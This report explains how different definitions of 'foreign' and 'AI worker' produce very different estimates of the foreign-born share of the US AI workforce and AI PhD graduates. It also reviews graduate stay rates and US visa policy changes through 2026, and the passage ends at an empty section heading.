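# Foreign-born share of the US AI workforce and AI PhD graduates

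## What the figures count

In December 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reported that more than half of the US artificial intelligence (AI) workforce was born abroad, and that most foreigners who earn a US doctorate in AI stay in the country. Governments care about such figures because visa policy determines which foreigners may study and work in a country, and so how many skilled people its AI companies, universities and armed forces can hire. The figures also matter to US competition with China, because experts credit the American lead in AI largely to the country's ability to attract, train and employ the world's best people, according to Axios' *A threat to American AI talent* (2019).

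The "more than half" figure is not based on a head count of AI workers. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold 2019), also published by CSET, presented evidence for the same claim three months before the December report. Its closest equivalent to a national count of AI workers was a count of computer scientists with graduate degrees, a little over half of whom were born abroad. Any such figure depends on who is counted as foreign and who is counted as working in AI, and other researchers have defined both groups differently.

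### Three meanings of "foreign"

Workforce surveys generally count anyone born outside the United States as foreign-born, regardless of current citizenship. An engineer who became an American citizen decades ago is still counted.

When universities report degrees to the federal government, they count students on temporary visas as nonresident graduates and group green card holders (permanent residents) with citizens. The January 2025 *AI Talent Report* from the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) uses these records and calls the nonresident graduates "non-U.S. citizens." That label is slightly imprecise, since green card holders are not citizens either.

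Studies of research conferences classify researchers by the country of their first degree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, defines Chinese-origin researchers as those with an undergraduate degree from China. This is practical because researchers' web pages usually list their degrees but seldom their birthplaces.

Two invented researchers illustrate how much the results can differ. Hao was born in Chengdu and earned his first degree there. He came to the United States on a student visa for a PhD, found a job, got a green card and later became a citizen. Meera was born in Hyderabad, moved to Ohio with her parents at age four, and had a green card long before college. She earned all her degrees at US universities.

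| | Birthplace (workforce surveys) | Visa at graduation (degree records) | First degree (conference studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao | Foreign-born | Nonresident graduate | Chinese-origin |
| Meera | Foreign-born | Grouped with US citizens | US-origin |

Hao is counted as foreign in every column, even though he has naturalized. Only a count by current citizenship would exclude him, and such a count can greatly reduce the foreign share. Zwetsloot and colleagues reported that more than half of the teaching and research staff in computer science and engineering at US universities were born abroad, and that around half of those had become citizens. Counting only noncitizens would put their foreign share at roughly a quarter of all such staff.

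Meera is foreign only by birthplace. People like her are fairly common at the top of the industry. Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* reports that most first-generation immigrants who lead top US AI companies came as children or international students. It also cites a count in which 77 percent of those companies had a founder who was a first- or second-generation immigrant. That definition is wider than any in the table because it includes second-generation immigrants, who are born in the United States.

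Visa status at graduation underestimates the foreign-born share of the graduating class because it leaves out everyone in Meera's position. For the workforce, the same figure can be too high, because some nonresident graduates go home. The first-degree test also underestimates the foreign-born share, and it misses more people. It counts a student who arrives from Seoul at eighteen for a bachelor's degree as US-origin, and noncitizens earned 11 percent of AI-relevant bachelor's degrees in 2022, by CEA's count. Americans who take a first degree abroad raise the figure, though there are probably few of them. Birthplace is correct by definition, but it is a poor guide to what a visa restriction would do, because it includes people like Meera, who never needed a student or work visa.

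Careful researchers mix these groups up too. The summary of the September 2019 paper gives the share of computer science graduate students who "were born abroad," but the figures in its body are for nonresident students. CSET made the same mistake in December, when its summary described two-thirds of graduate students as born abroad and its findings described the same students as international. Both summaries therefore understate the foreign-born share. *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, uses the exact term, "temporary visa holders," for similar data.

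### Who counts as an AI worker

AI work has no official definition or occupation code of its own. Zwetsloot and colleagues compare three estimates of the worldwide total. Element AI, a Canadian company, found roughly 22,000 researchers with PhDs who could work on AI research, and thought only about a quarter of them knew enough to help turn research into applications. The research institute of the Chinese company Tencent put the number of researchers and practitioners at about 300,000. Diffbot, an AI firm, found more than 700,000 people skilled in machine learning. The largest estimate is over thirty times the smallest, but all three could be right because Element AI was looking for people able to advance the field, while the other two seem to have included people with basic machine learning skills, or just software skills.

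Studies of the foreign-born share rely on proxies for AI work, such as having an AI-relevant degree. Economists at CEA marked 154 of the 2,320 fields in which US universities report degrees as relevant to AI software or hardware. They preferred training to current occupation because someone trained in machine learning may work in finance today and at an AI lab next year. They deliberately made the list broad because US universities awarded only 205 PhDs in the field named "Artificial intelligence" in 2022, against 1,484 in "Computer science," and many of those computer scientists could do the same work. As a result, the list includes computer game programming, mechanical engineering and welding engineering technology, many of whose graduates will never work on AI. It still misses people without degrees, including some whom OpenAI hired just out of high school.

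Analysts who start from workforce surveys instead count people in computer and mathematical occupations, usually above some level of education. Zwetsloot and colleagues counted people with graduate degrees in computer science and engineering, partly because these people held most of the important roles on AI teams and partly because the data were better. Their count includes many people who don't work on AI and omits AI workers with degrees in fields such as physics and statistics.

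The education cutoff can greatly change the measured foreign-born share. According to a 2024 National Science Board report cited by the Association of American Universities (AAU), 19 percent of all workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) were foreign-born, compared with 43 percent of scientists and engineers with doctorates. No cutoff stays right for long, either. Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that tools such as TensorFlow, which automate parts of machine learning development, already let AI teams hire software engineers with less specialized skills. As teams hire more of these engineers, the foreign-born share of the AI workforce may fall even if no foreign-born workers leave the country.

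Job titles, unlike degrees, show what people do now. Researchers can collect them from online profiles, but coverage is uneven. Element AI, for example, relied on LinkedIn, which relatively few people in China use. Immigration records also contain career data, and CSET analyzed 43,000 of them for AI professionals. Because these records cover only immigrants, they can show where foreign workers studied but cannot be used to calculate a foreign-born share.

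The narrowest stand-in for the AI workforce is the group of people with papers at a leading conference, which in most studies is NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems). Its 2025 meeting accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Using one conference makes it easy to compare years, but it tilts the sample toward academics, who have more reason to publish than company researchers do. Engineers who build products from other people's research hardly appear.

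### Stock and flow

The stock of AI workers is everyone employed in the field at a given moment. A flow is the number who join or leave over a period, such as this year's graduates or this year's arrivals from abroad. CEA describes three channels that change the stock: people gain skills at US colleges, people with skills immigrate or emigrate, and people already in the country switch into or out of AI work. Degree records cover only the first channel, so they leave out, for example, an engineer who arrives with a degree from Toronto. CSET estimated in 2019 that only somewhat more than half of the international AI workers who enter the US labor market each year studied at US universities.

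New entrants change the foreign-born share of the workforce slowly. Suppose that 100,000 people work in AI, half of them foreign-born, and that 5,000 more join in a year while nobody leaves. If 65 percent of the newcomers are foreign-born, the share in the whole workforce rises from 50 percent to 50.7. If only 30 percent are, it falls to 49.0. A new visa restriction could therefore cut arrivals sharply but barely change the workforce share for several years. For the same reason, a high foreign-born share today is weak evidence about who is now entering the workforce. In *Brain Freeze*, Clemens, Neufeld and Nice (2025) consider a sustained one-third drop in foreign STEM graduates because a single bad year would have little effect.

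### From student visa to green card

The usual route from a US university into the permanent workforce has four stages, and since July 2026 the government has tried to change the rules at three of them.

Congress created the F-1 student visa for people who keep a residence abroad and come temporarily, solely to study, according to *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a proposed rule from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Students may remain for the "duration of status," meaning as long as they keep to the conditions of the visa. In July 2026 DHS issued a rule, since struck down in court, to replace this with a fixed stay of no more than four years, after which students would have had to apply for an extension, according to Rahman in *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*. The limit would have affected doctoral students most. The president of the MIT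 local of UE, a union that represents graduate workers, calls it "unheard-of" to finish a PhD in four years in UE's *Federal Court Overturns Rule Limiting International Higher Ed Workers’ Stays in U.S* (2026).

A federal judge in Boston, F. Dennis Saylor, blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect in September and struck it down on November 16. He wrote that DHS had not adequately explained how the new system would help it find fraud (Connolly and Rose, 2026, *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap*). Duration of status therefore still applies.

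Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets people on a student visa take a job directly related to their field of study after they graduate. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) reports that OPT currently allows 12 months of work at each level of education, plus 24 months for a STEM degree. Someone with a new PhD in computer science can therefore usually work for up to three years. In October 2026 DHS proposed to charge $70,000 for a student's initial OPT and $30,000 for any later period, citing fraud and the protection of American workers. *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (Alonso, 2026) reports that dozens of colleges replied that they could not afford the fee, and that colleges also warned that passing it on to students would create an unfair "pay-to-play" system. DHS had not finalized the rule when UE wrote about it on November 24.

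A graduate who wants to stay longer typically needs an employer to petition for an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled jobs. The United States issues 65,000 H-1Bs a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Universities have easier access to H-1Bs than companies do. *Strengthening America’s AI Workforce* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites research in which longer visa backlogs led more STEM graduates to settle for academic jobs.

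The cost of an H-1B is in dispute. President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on certain new applications, but a judge barred the government from collecting it, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the judge's order (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, Reuters, 2026). In September Trump extended the fee to September 21, 2027 (*Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, The New Indian Express, 2026), although the courts were still blocking it. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (DHS, 2026), a rule proposed in August, would add $103,265 to every petition that falls under the annual cap, including those for people with advanced degrees. A company that wanted to keep a graduate on after OPT would normally have to pay this added fee.

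The last stage is the green card. The employer usually needs to get a labor certification first, by showing that suitable American workers are not available. IFP describes the process as lengthy and wants the Labor Department to shorten it for AI jobs by adding them to its list of shortage occupations. The list once included engineers and scientists but now covers only nurses and physical therapists. ITIF asks for a faster green card process for foreign graduates, especially in computer science and engineering.

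Processing applications faster would not increase the number of employment-based green cards, because Congress fixes that number. The law also limits how many can go to people born in any one country, so the wait depends heavily on birthplace. In 2019, CSET cited an estimate that an Indian with a new AI doctorate and an employer willing to sponsor them would wait around 50 years.

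## Degree records and workforce surveys

### Where the 2019 shares came from

According to CSET's December report, more than half of AI workers in the United States and about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs were born abroad. The endnotes of the September 2019 paper are the best guide to these figures. For workers, that paper used National Science Board data for 2015, in which 51 percent of computer scientists with master's degrees and 59 percent of those with PhDs were born abroad. Remco Zwetsloot was the lead author of both papers, so the December report probably relies on the same data.

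In computing jobs, people with master's degrees far outnumber people with PhDs, so the foreign-born share of the two groups combined must have been close to 51 or 52 percent, a thin majority. Among engineers, 55 percent of those with PhDs were foreign-born but only 35 percent of those with master's degrees, so including engineers would probably have pulled the total below half. The highest shares that Zwetsloot and colleagues cite are for Silicon Valley, where around 65 percent of computer and mathematics professionals with at least a bachelor's degree were foreign-born, as were 70 percent of those aged 25 to 44.

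The student figures come from the Taulbee survey, an annual survey of university computing departments. In 2017 nonresidents made up 62 percent of PhD students and around 70 percent of master's students in computer science, information science and computer engineering, so the two-thirds figure falls between these shares. CSET estimated that US universities produced about 44,000 international master's graduates and 3,000 international PhD graduates a year in AI-related fields. The two-thirds figure therefore mostly describes master's students, while CSET's claims about who stays in the country are about PhD graduates.

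### Degrees

CEA drew its list of 154 AI-relevant fields from IPEDS, the federal database of university degrees. There was no existing list of this kind, so its economists rated the fields themselves, with advice from industry experts. They judged whether each field prepares people for software work, such as designing and training models, or for hardware work, from chip design to data centers. They then rated the link as direct or indirect, and dropped fields with no link to either. In engineering, for example, they rated chemical engineering as directly relevant to hardware, metallurgical engineering as indirectly relevant, and astronautical engineering as irrelevant.

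The text of the report lists the field "Artificial Intelligence" under hardware, but the appendix lists it under software. The appendix also lists computer software engineering under hardware. These errors move graduates between the hardware and software categories without changing the total. The breadth of the list has a larger effect. Engineering accounted for 41.9 percent of the AI-relevant degrees awarded in 2022, compared with 36.5 percent for computer and information sciences.

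Nonresident graduates earned 59 percent of AI-relevant PhDs that year, compared with 11 percent of bachelor's degrees. Their share of master's degrees had ranged between 40 and 60 percent over the previous five years. They earn only about 20 percent of PhDs in subjects outside the list. CEA's summary gives their share of AI-relevant PhDs as "nearly half," but 59 percent is the better figure because the body of the report shows the share above 50 percent since 2003. "Nearly half" may come from the figure for science and engineering as a whole, where CEA says noncitizens earn around half of PhDs.

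The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has since applied CEA's list to the degrees awarded in 2024. Nonresidents earned 67 percent of master's degrees and 55 percent of PhDs in the software fields. In the hardware fields, they earned 53 percent of master's degrees and 56 percent of PhDs. Software produced about 6,000 PhDs and hardware about 9,600, so nonresidents earned about 56 percent of the PhDs overall, three percentage points below CEA's figure for 2022.

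Master's programs have changed much more. Software master's degrees rose 82 percent in two years, to about 95,000, with roughly 64,000 going to nonresidents. That is well above the 44,000 CSET estimated in 2019 for all AI-related fields, although CSET used a different list of fields.

The AI Index also includes a far narrower count of AI PhDs from the Taulbee survey. In 2024, 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, academia or government, up from 362 in 2022. CEA's fields produced about 35 times as many PhDs in the United States alone. Stanford HAI breaks down the 442 by employer, not residency, so the count doesn't show a foreign share. Earlier editions of the Index used mainly computer science degrees, and the 2026 edition is the first to use CEA's list. Comparing a nonresident share from an older edition with the new 55 or 67 percent would therefore mix changes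 in the student body with the change in definition.

The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) puts the share of computer and information science doctorates that went to temporary visa holders at 61 percent in 2024, compared with 54 percent in engineering, 52 percent in mathematics and statistics, and 38 percent across all of science and engineering. The Taulbee figure for computer science in 2017 was 62 percent. It covers students rather than graduates, but together the two figures suggest that little changed in seven years.

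### Workers

The newest workforce figures, also from the National Science Board, are for 2023. Among computer and mathematical scientists working in the United States that year, 57 percent of those with doctorates and 49 percent of those with master's degrees were born abroad.

These shares come from the National Survey of College Graduates, a federal sample survey. They cover employed civilians aged 25 to 75 who have at least a bachelor's degree, grouped by current occupation and highest degree. The shares therefore exclude a 23-year-old engineer at an AI lab and do not count a computer science PhD who now manages an investment fund as a computer scientist.

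Both shares are two points lower than in 2015. That is a small change for a sample survey, and the groups may differ slightly, because the Board's category includes mathematicians while Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote only of computer scientists. Even so, it is no longer safe to say that more than half of computer scientists with graduate degrees are foreign-born. The master's group, which is larger, is now just under half foreign-born, so the combined share could be above or below 50 percent. Among all scientists and engineers with doctorates, the foreign-born share rose slightly, from 43 percent in the Board's 2024 edition to 46 percent in 2023.

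Many of these workers no longer need a visa. Of the computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, 71 percent were US citizens by birth or naturalization and 29 percent were noncitizens, so about half of the foreign-born group had become citizens. The National Science Board found that among all foreign-born science and engineering workers, 55 percent had naturalized, 21 percent had green cards and 24 percent held temporary visas.

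Wider definitions give much lower shares. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026), which draws on the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, reports that 22 percent of the 36 million STEM workers in 2023 were foreign-born, compared with 20 percent of all US workers. The two shares are close because the Board's definition of STEM includes nurses, carpenters, electricians and farmers, and about half of all STEM workers under that definition have no bachelor's degree. In science and engineering occupations alone, which include software developers, the share was 28 percent in 2024.

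The American Community Survey also shows that some foreign-born workers were US citizens from birth, so they were never immigrants in the usual sense. This group includes about 94,000 of the 151,000 STEM workers born in Germany, and many of those 94,000 are probably the children of American soldiers. Citizens from birth make up only 5 percent of all foreign-born STEM workers, so they hardly affect the totals.

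CSET later adopted its own wide definition. Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021), in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, searched the Labor Department's descriptions of occupations for terms such as "machine learning" and "software," then reviewed the matches by hand. They chose 54 occupations, which employed 14 million people in 2018, and divided them into four groups. Naturalized citizens and noncitizens together made up 26.5 percent of the core technical group, which includes software developers, and 23.4 percent of the group whose members could move into technical AI work with a little training. They made up 14.6 percent of the product group and 12.8 percent of the commercial group, below their 17.3 percent share of all US workers.

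Weighted by group size, these figures imply that about 20 percent of workers in the 54 occupations were foreign-born. CSET published these data only 13 months after reporting a share of more than half. The two shares can both be right because the lower one rests on a broad definition of the AI workforce. Gehlhaus and Mutis wanted to include everyone who could help develop or sell an AI product, and they counted whole occupations, including marketing managers, data entry keyers and aircraft mechanics. Even in their core technical group, nearly 28 percent of workers had no bachelor's degree and only 2.3 percent had a doctorate. *The U.S. AI Workforce*, a CSET update with 2022 data, puts the AI occupations at 10.4 percent of all US workers.

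A narrower definition gives a higher share. According to Axios' *U.S. needs more scientists from abroad to compete with China, study says* (2023), 83 percent of people with computer and information science doctorates who work in US research and development are foreign-born. That is 26 percentage points above the Board's figure for computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates, probably because the Axios figure selects people by the field of their doctorate and excludes anyone who does not work in research and development.

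| Group | Foreign-born share | Year of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing PhDs in research and development | 83% | Published 2023 | Axios |
| Computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates | 57% | 2023 | National Science Board |
| Computer and mathematical scientists with master's degrees | 49% | 2023 | National Science Board |
| All workers in science and engineering occupations | 28% | 2024 | National Science Board |
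| CSET's core technical AI occupations | 26.5% | 2018 | Gehlhaus and Mutis |
| All STEM workers | 22% | 2023 | National Science Board |
| All 54 of CSET's AI occupations | about 20% | 2018 | Calculated from Gehlhaus and Mutis |

### Computer scientists as a stand-in

Many computer scientists do not work on AI, so the foreign-born share of AI workers could differ a lot from the share among computer scientists. *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*, from the think tank EIG, lists estimates of the US AI workforce ranging from 40,300 (computer and information research scientists) to 285,235 (AI jobs).

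CSET's latest attempt to count the people who build AI systems uses job postings. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, had experts label about a thousand postings, used those labels to write rules for labeling 50,000 more, and trained a classifier on the result. On 108 postings held back for testing, the classifier found about 96 percent of the AI development jobs, and 86 percent of the postings it flagged were in fact AI development jobs. The researchers then multiplied the share of AI development postings in each occupation by the number of people employed in it.

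Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita put the number of AI development workers at 519,000 in March 2026. CSET's older occupation-based definition gave nearly 28 million with the same data. Job titles were a weak guide to AI development work, since 94 percent of postings for machine learning engineers were for AI development but only 52 percent of postings for data scientists were. The method assumes that current employees resemble the people employers are advertising for, which Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge nobody has tested directly for AI jobs. They give no figures on birthplace, so the foreign-born share of the 519,000 remains unknown.

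A rough calculation shows how much the foreign-born share of AI developers depends on their education. If 10 percent of developers had PhDs, 40 percent had master's degrees and 50 percent had only bachelor's degrees, about 35 percent would be foreign-born. This estimate uses the Board's shares for computer and mathematical scientists, which are 57 percent at doctoral level and 49 percent at master's level. For the bachelor's group, it uses the 20 percent that the Board reports across all science and engineering occupations, though the share in computing may be higher. Excluding everyone without a graduate degree would raise the foreign-born share only to about half.

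AI developers can therefore have a clear foreign-born majority only if they are foreign-born more often than other computing workers with the same education. The 83 percent share in research and development and the 65 percent share in Silicon Valley, a center of AI hiring, suggest that they are. ITIF's *US Ranks 10th Among OECD Countries in Share of Employees* (2023) offers weaker evidence. It reports that, among 24 countries, the United States had the second-largest gap between the foreign-born share of AI workers and that of all workers with a postsecondary degree. But people in computing are more often foreign-born than other graduates, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

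The foreign-born share of computer scientists with graduate degrees is probably a low estimate for AI researchers with PhDs and a misleading one for everyone whose job involves AI. It is plausible that most of the half-million people who build AI systems are foreign-born, but no survey has shown it.

### New students

Visa policy affects enrollment before it affects degree counts, and international enrollment has fallen two years in a row. The National Science Board found that the number of international students in US science and engineering degree programs fell 9 percent from 2024 to 2025. The drop was concentrated in master's programs, where international enrollment fell 24 percent.

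Newer figures from Open Doors, the Institute of International Education's annual count, cover all subjects, so they are less informative about AI. The United States hosted 1.1 million international students in 2025-26 (Childs, 2026, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*), but new enrollments fell 17.7 percent that year (Nair, 2026, *11 charts that explain the latest US international student data*).

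Preliminary data for fall 2026 show a further decline. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that total international enrollment fell 9 percent and graduate enrollment fell 15 percent. The number of people on OPT also fell, for the first time in five years. *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a 15 percent fall in new students, based on responses from 809 institutions. The institutions cited visa applications, travel restrictions, costs and students choosing other countries. With the previous year's drop, this would leave new enrollments about 30 percent below their 2024-25 level, though the 2026 figure is preliminary.

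Such a decline would reduce the number of foreign graduates much more than their share. If 24 percent fewer nonresidents earned software master's degrees, in line with the 2025 enrollment drop, and the number of residents stayed the same, the nonresident total would fall from about 64,000 a year to 48,000. The nonresident share would fall only from 67 percent to 61 percent.

The share would fall even less if fewer Americans graduated too, which may happen. The number of undergraduates majoring in computer science at four-year universities fell 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Most of these students are probably Americans, since US residents earn 89 percent of bachelor's degrees in the software fields. The foreign share of graduates could therefore stay high while the total number of graduates falls.

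## Career histories and surveys of graduates

Degree records end at graduation, so they cannot show how many foreign graduates work in the United States afterward. Researchers have instead compiled career histories, surveyed graduates and tracked the addresses on their scientific papers. Every method shows that most foreign PhD graduates stay in the country for at least five years. The results differ more for later years, and none of the methods covers the much larger group with master's degrees.

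### The 2019 career histories

For its December 2019 report, CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 people who had recently earned AI PhDs at US universities, which showed where graduates worked rather than where they planned to work. Around 90 percent of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years.

More than 90 percent of graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China stayed in the United States, compared with about 75 percent of Europeans. Most of those who left went to US allies and partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and less than 20 percent went to China. If fewer than a fifth of foreign AI PhD graduates left within five years, then at most about four of every 100 went to China in that period.

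In CSET's data, the share of graduates who stayed to work right after graduation was about the same in 2018 as in 2014. Many people at the time believed that Chinese graduates mostly went home. Remco Zwetsloot, in the political science publication Good Authority, cites a 2018 Pentagon report that wrongly stated that "nearly all" Chinese STEM graduate students did so. People who feared an exodus usually relied on a Chinese government statistic that eight students returned in 2018 for every ten who went abroad. That ratio covers students of every subject and level in every foreign country, so it is a poor guide to how many people with AI doctorates from US universities leave.

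CSET published its five-year stay rate in 2019, so the rate covers only people who graduated by about 2014, most of whom had found jobs before Donald Trump first took office. Career histories also leave out people whom researchers cannot find. Researchers in the United States often rely on LinkedIn and may have more trouble finding graduates who returned to China. If CSET missed more graduates who left than graduates who stayed, the true stay rate is lower than the one it reported.

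The lack of data on master's graduates is a bigger gap. Zwetsloot writes that they made up 79 percent of foreign AI graduates, while PhDs made up 5 percent. CSET found no government survey or other source that tracked the careers of master's graduates, and asked for one. The finding that most foreign AI graduates stay in the United States therefore applies only to PhD graduates, roughly 5 percent of the total.

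### Why other stay rates are lower

The most complete survey of new PhDs is the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates, which more than 90 percent of graduates answer. It includes a question about where they intend to live in the following year. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) found that 87 percent of foreign computer science graduates in 2017 planned to stay, compared with 79 percent in mathematics and 69 percent in agriculture. Across all STEM fields, the rate for Chinese graduates fell from 95 percent in 2000–2005 to 87 percent in 2012–2017. Among Chinese computer scientists it was still nearly 95 percent in 2016–17, although preliminary data for 2018 showed a drop to 90 percent.

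Surveys that look longer after graduation give lower figures. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot's 2022 CSET report on long-term stay rates found that 77 percent of foreign STEM PhDs who graduated between 2000 and 2015 were living in the United States in 2017. The rate was at least 65 percent for every graduating class since 2000, according to a passage quoted by the Institute for Progress. Jauregui-Volpe's *New Data Show U.S. Retains Significant Share of Foreign Science and Engineering* reports a newer federal count of people on temporary visas who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019. Of these 44,450 graduates, 32,650 (73 percent) were still in the country in 2023.

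The federal stay rate of 73 percent is lower than CSET's "more than 80" partly because the two cover different graduates. The federal count includes fields such as agriculture, whose foreign graduates are less likely to stay, while AI draws many of its students from China, India and Iran, whose graduates are more likely to. Some of the difference could also reflect a real decline after 2014, and no published career data on AI graduates are recent enough to rule that out. The nearest substitute is *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up of 100 elite researchers that found 87 still at US institutions.

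The federal survey behind most long-term stay rates reaches only about a tenth of past graduates, and those abroad answer less often, which probably makes the stay rate look too high. Partly for this reason, *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses publications instead of surveys. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to match about 800,000 STEM dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with each graduate's later scientific papers, then used the affiliations on those papers to identify the country where the graduate was based. About 10 percent of the scientists had left the United States within five years, 20 percent within ten and 25 percent within fifteen. Among those whose dissertations concerned AI, between 20 and 30 percent had left within fifteen years.

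Those figures look similar to CSET's, but they include Americans, who seldom leave, so the share of foreigners who left must be higher. Suppose that 60 percent of the AI graduates were foreign and that 5 percent of the Americans moved abroad. An overall departure rate of 20 to 30 percent would then mean that 30 to 47 percent of the foreigners left and only 53 to 70 percent stayed for fifteen years. CSET expected stay rates to remain high after its five-year window, but this estimate suggests a considerable loss.

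Shvadron and colleagues may overstate the loss, however, because they could follow only people who kept publishing, and their main results require at least five papers. About 60 percent of AI PhDs go to companies, according to CSET, and many of them publish little there. The data would therefore include a professor who moved to Zurich but miss an engineer who has spent fifteen years at a US company without publishing.

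| Source | Group | Measure | Share staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and colleagues | Foreign computer science PhDs, 2017 | Plan to live in the US the next year | 87% |
| CSET | Foreign AI PhDs | Still in the US after five years | Over 80% |
| Corrigan and colleagues | Foreign STEM PhDs, 2000–2015 | Living in the US in 2017 | 77% |
| Jauregui-Volpe | Science and engineering PhDs on temporary visas, 2017–2019 | Living in the US in 2023 | 73% |
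| Shvadron and colleagues | Publishing AI PhDs of all nationalities | Had not moved abroad after fifteen years | 70–80% |

Stay rates determine how much of the foreign share of a graduating class carries over into the US workforce. In federal degree records for 2022, 59 percent of new AI PhDs were foreign. If 80 percent of the foreigners and 95 percent of the Americans stay, 47 foreigners and 39 Americans remain from every 100 graduates, and the foreign share falls to about 55 percent. The rate for Americans is an assumption, but a safe one, since in 2012–2017, 96 percent of domestic STEM graduates planned to stay.

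The result is not very sensitive to the stay rate. If 73 percent of foreign graduates stayed, as in the newer federal count, they would still make up 53 percent of the graduates who remain. They would fall below half only if their stay rate dropped below 66 percent, which may well happen over fifteen years but would be unusual over five.

### Why graduates stay or leave

The best evidence on motives comes from a small survey in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020). CSET invited 2,325 people who had earned PhDs from the top 20 US AI programs in the previous ten years, and 254 (11 percent) replied. Of these, 211 worked in the United States and 43 abroad.

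When asked to explain in their own words why they had left, half of the 43 mentioned family, 35 percent mentioned research opportunities elsewhere, and only 23 percent, or about ten people, mentioned immigration. When the researchers gave them a list of possible reasons, 33 percent marked the US immigration system as extremely relevant. The survey's totals imply that about a dozen of the 43 were US citizens, who did not need a visa, so immigration probably mattered more to the foreigners than these percentages suggest.

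Of 69 noncitizen graduates working in the United States, 60 percent reported significant difficulties with the immigration system. Only 12 percent of noncitizens working in other countries had such difficulties there, though that is just three people out of 24. More than three-quarters of those who had trouble in the United States said it made them more likely to leave. Still, 74 percent of noncitizens working in the country planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship. Graduates seem to have put up with a system they disliked under the 2019 rules because the jobs were good, but this is weak evidence about what they would do under much harsher rules.

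Aiken and colleagues call the sample representative by nationality, gender and country of employment, but 58 percent of respondents were US citizens, while about 60 percent of computer science PhD graduates are foreign. The top programs may admit more Americans, or foreign graduates may have been less willing to answer questions about their immigration status.

Immigration rules may also affect where graduates work after they decide to stay. In CSET's career data, more than 40 percent of American graduates in the private sector worked at small companies, compared with less than 20 percent of foreign graduates. CSET attributes the gap to the cost of sponsoring a visa and the long, inflexible timelines, which are harder for start-ups to manage than for large companies. It also notes that the United States has no suitable visa for graduates who want to found a company. This explanation is plausible,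 but the gap could also arise because foreign graduates prefer large employers for their pay or security.

### Proposals and new restrictions

In 2019, CSET proposed changes that would have made it easier for foreign graduates to stay in the United States. It wanted Congress to write Optional Practical Training (OPT) into law, since the program rests on regulations that an administration can rewrite. It also proposed a direct path from student status to a work visa, a visa for entrepreneurs, and an exemption from the green card caps for graduates in demand. To address security concerns, it favored better information and coordination with allies over broad bans.

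Since 2025 the Trump administration has moved in the opposite direction. Its best-known measure, the $100,000 H-1B fee, affects US graduates less than its size suggests, because it does not apply to people already in the country on student visas, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). In June 2026 a judge blocked the fee in a suit by 20 Democratic state attorneys general, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never authorized. Raymond reports that few employers had paid it. In September the government was still appealing that ruling, and the US Chamber of Commerce was still appealing its loss in a separate challenge to the fee.

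DHS has also changed the lottery it holds when employers request more H-1Bs than the cap allows. A rule that took effect in February 2026 enters workers at the highest of four wage levels four times and those at the lowest level once. A worker's level depends on how their salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. The rule should therefore improve the odds for new PhDs with generous offers from AI labs and reduce them for master's graduates on ordinary starting salaries.

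The proposed fee on Optional Practical Training (OPT) would probably affect most foreign graduates who want to stay in the United States. In the 2020 survey, 84 percent of noncitizen AI PhDs working in the country had used OPT. The Institute for Progress (2026), in *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration*, warns that charging a total of $100,000 for the two OPT periods would devastate the country's most important source of foreign talent. Alonso (2026), in *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, reports that the administration expects universities to pay.

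If DHS adopted both this fee and its proposed $103,265 H-1B charge, the fees for a graduate who used the full three years of OPT and then took a company job could total $203,265. A leading AI lab might pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but few start-ups could afford it, so the gap in start-up employment would probably widen.

Other measures affect students before they graduate. In spring 2025 immigration officials terminated the records that keep thousands of foreign students in legal status, then restored them after repeated defeats in court. In August the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year. It did so under powers it already had, so opponents have no new rule to challenge in court. Few AI students can have lost visas this way, but the risk may discourage others from coming.

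Restrictions on foreign students matter more to the AI workforce than restrictions on workers recruited from abroad. About 70 percent of the immigrants whom AI companies sponsored for green cards had studied at US universities, according to CSET.

### Do foreign graduates displace Americans?

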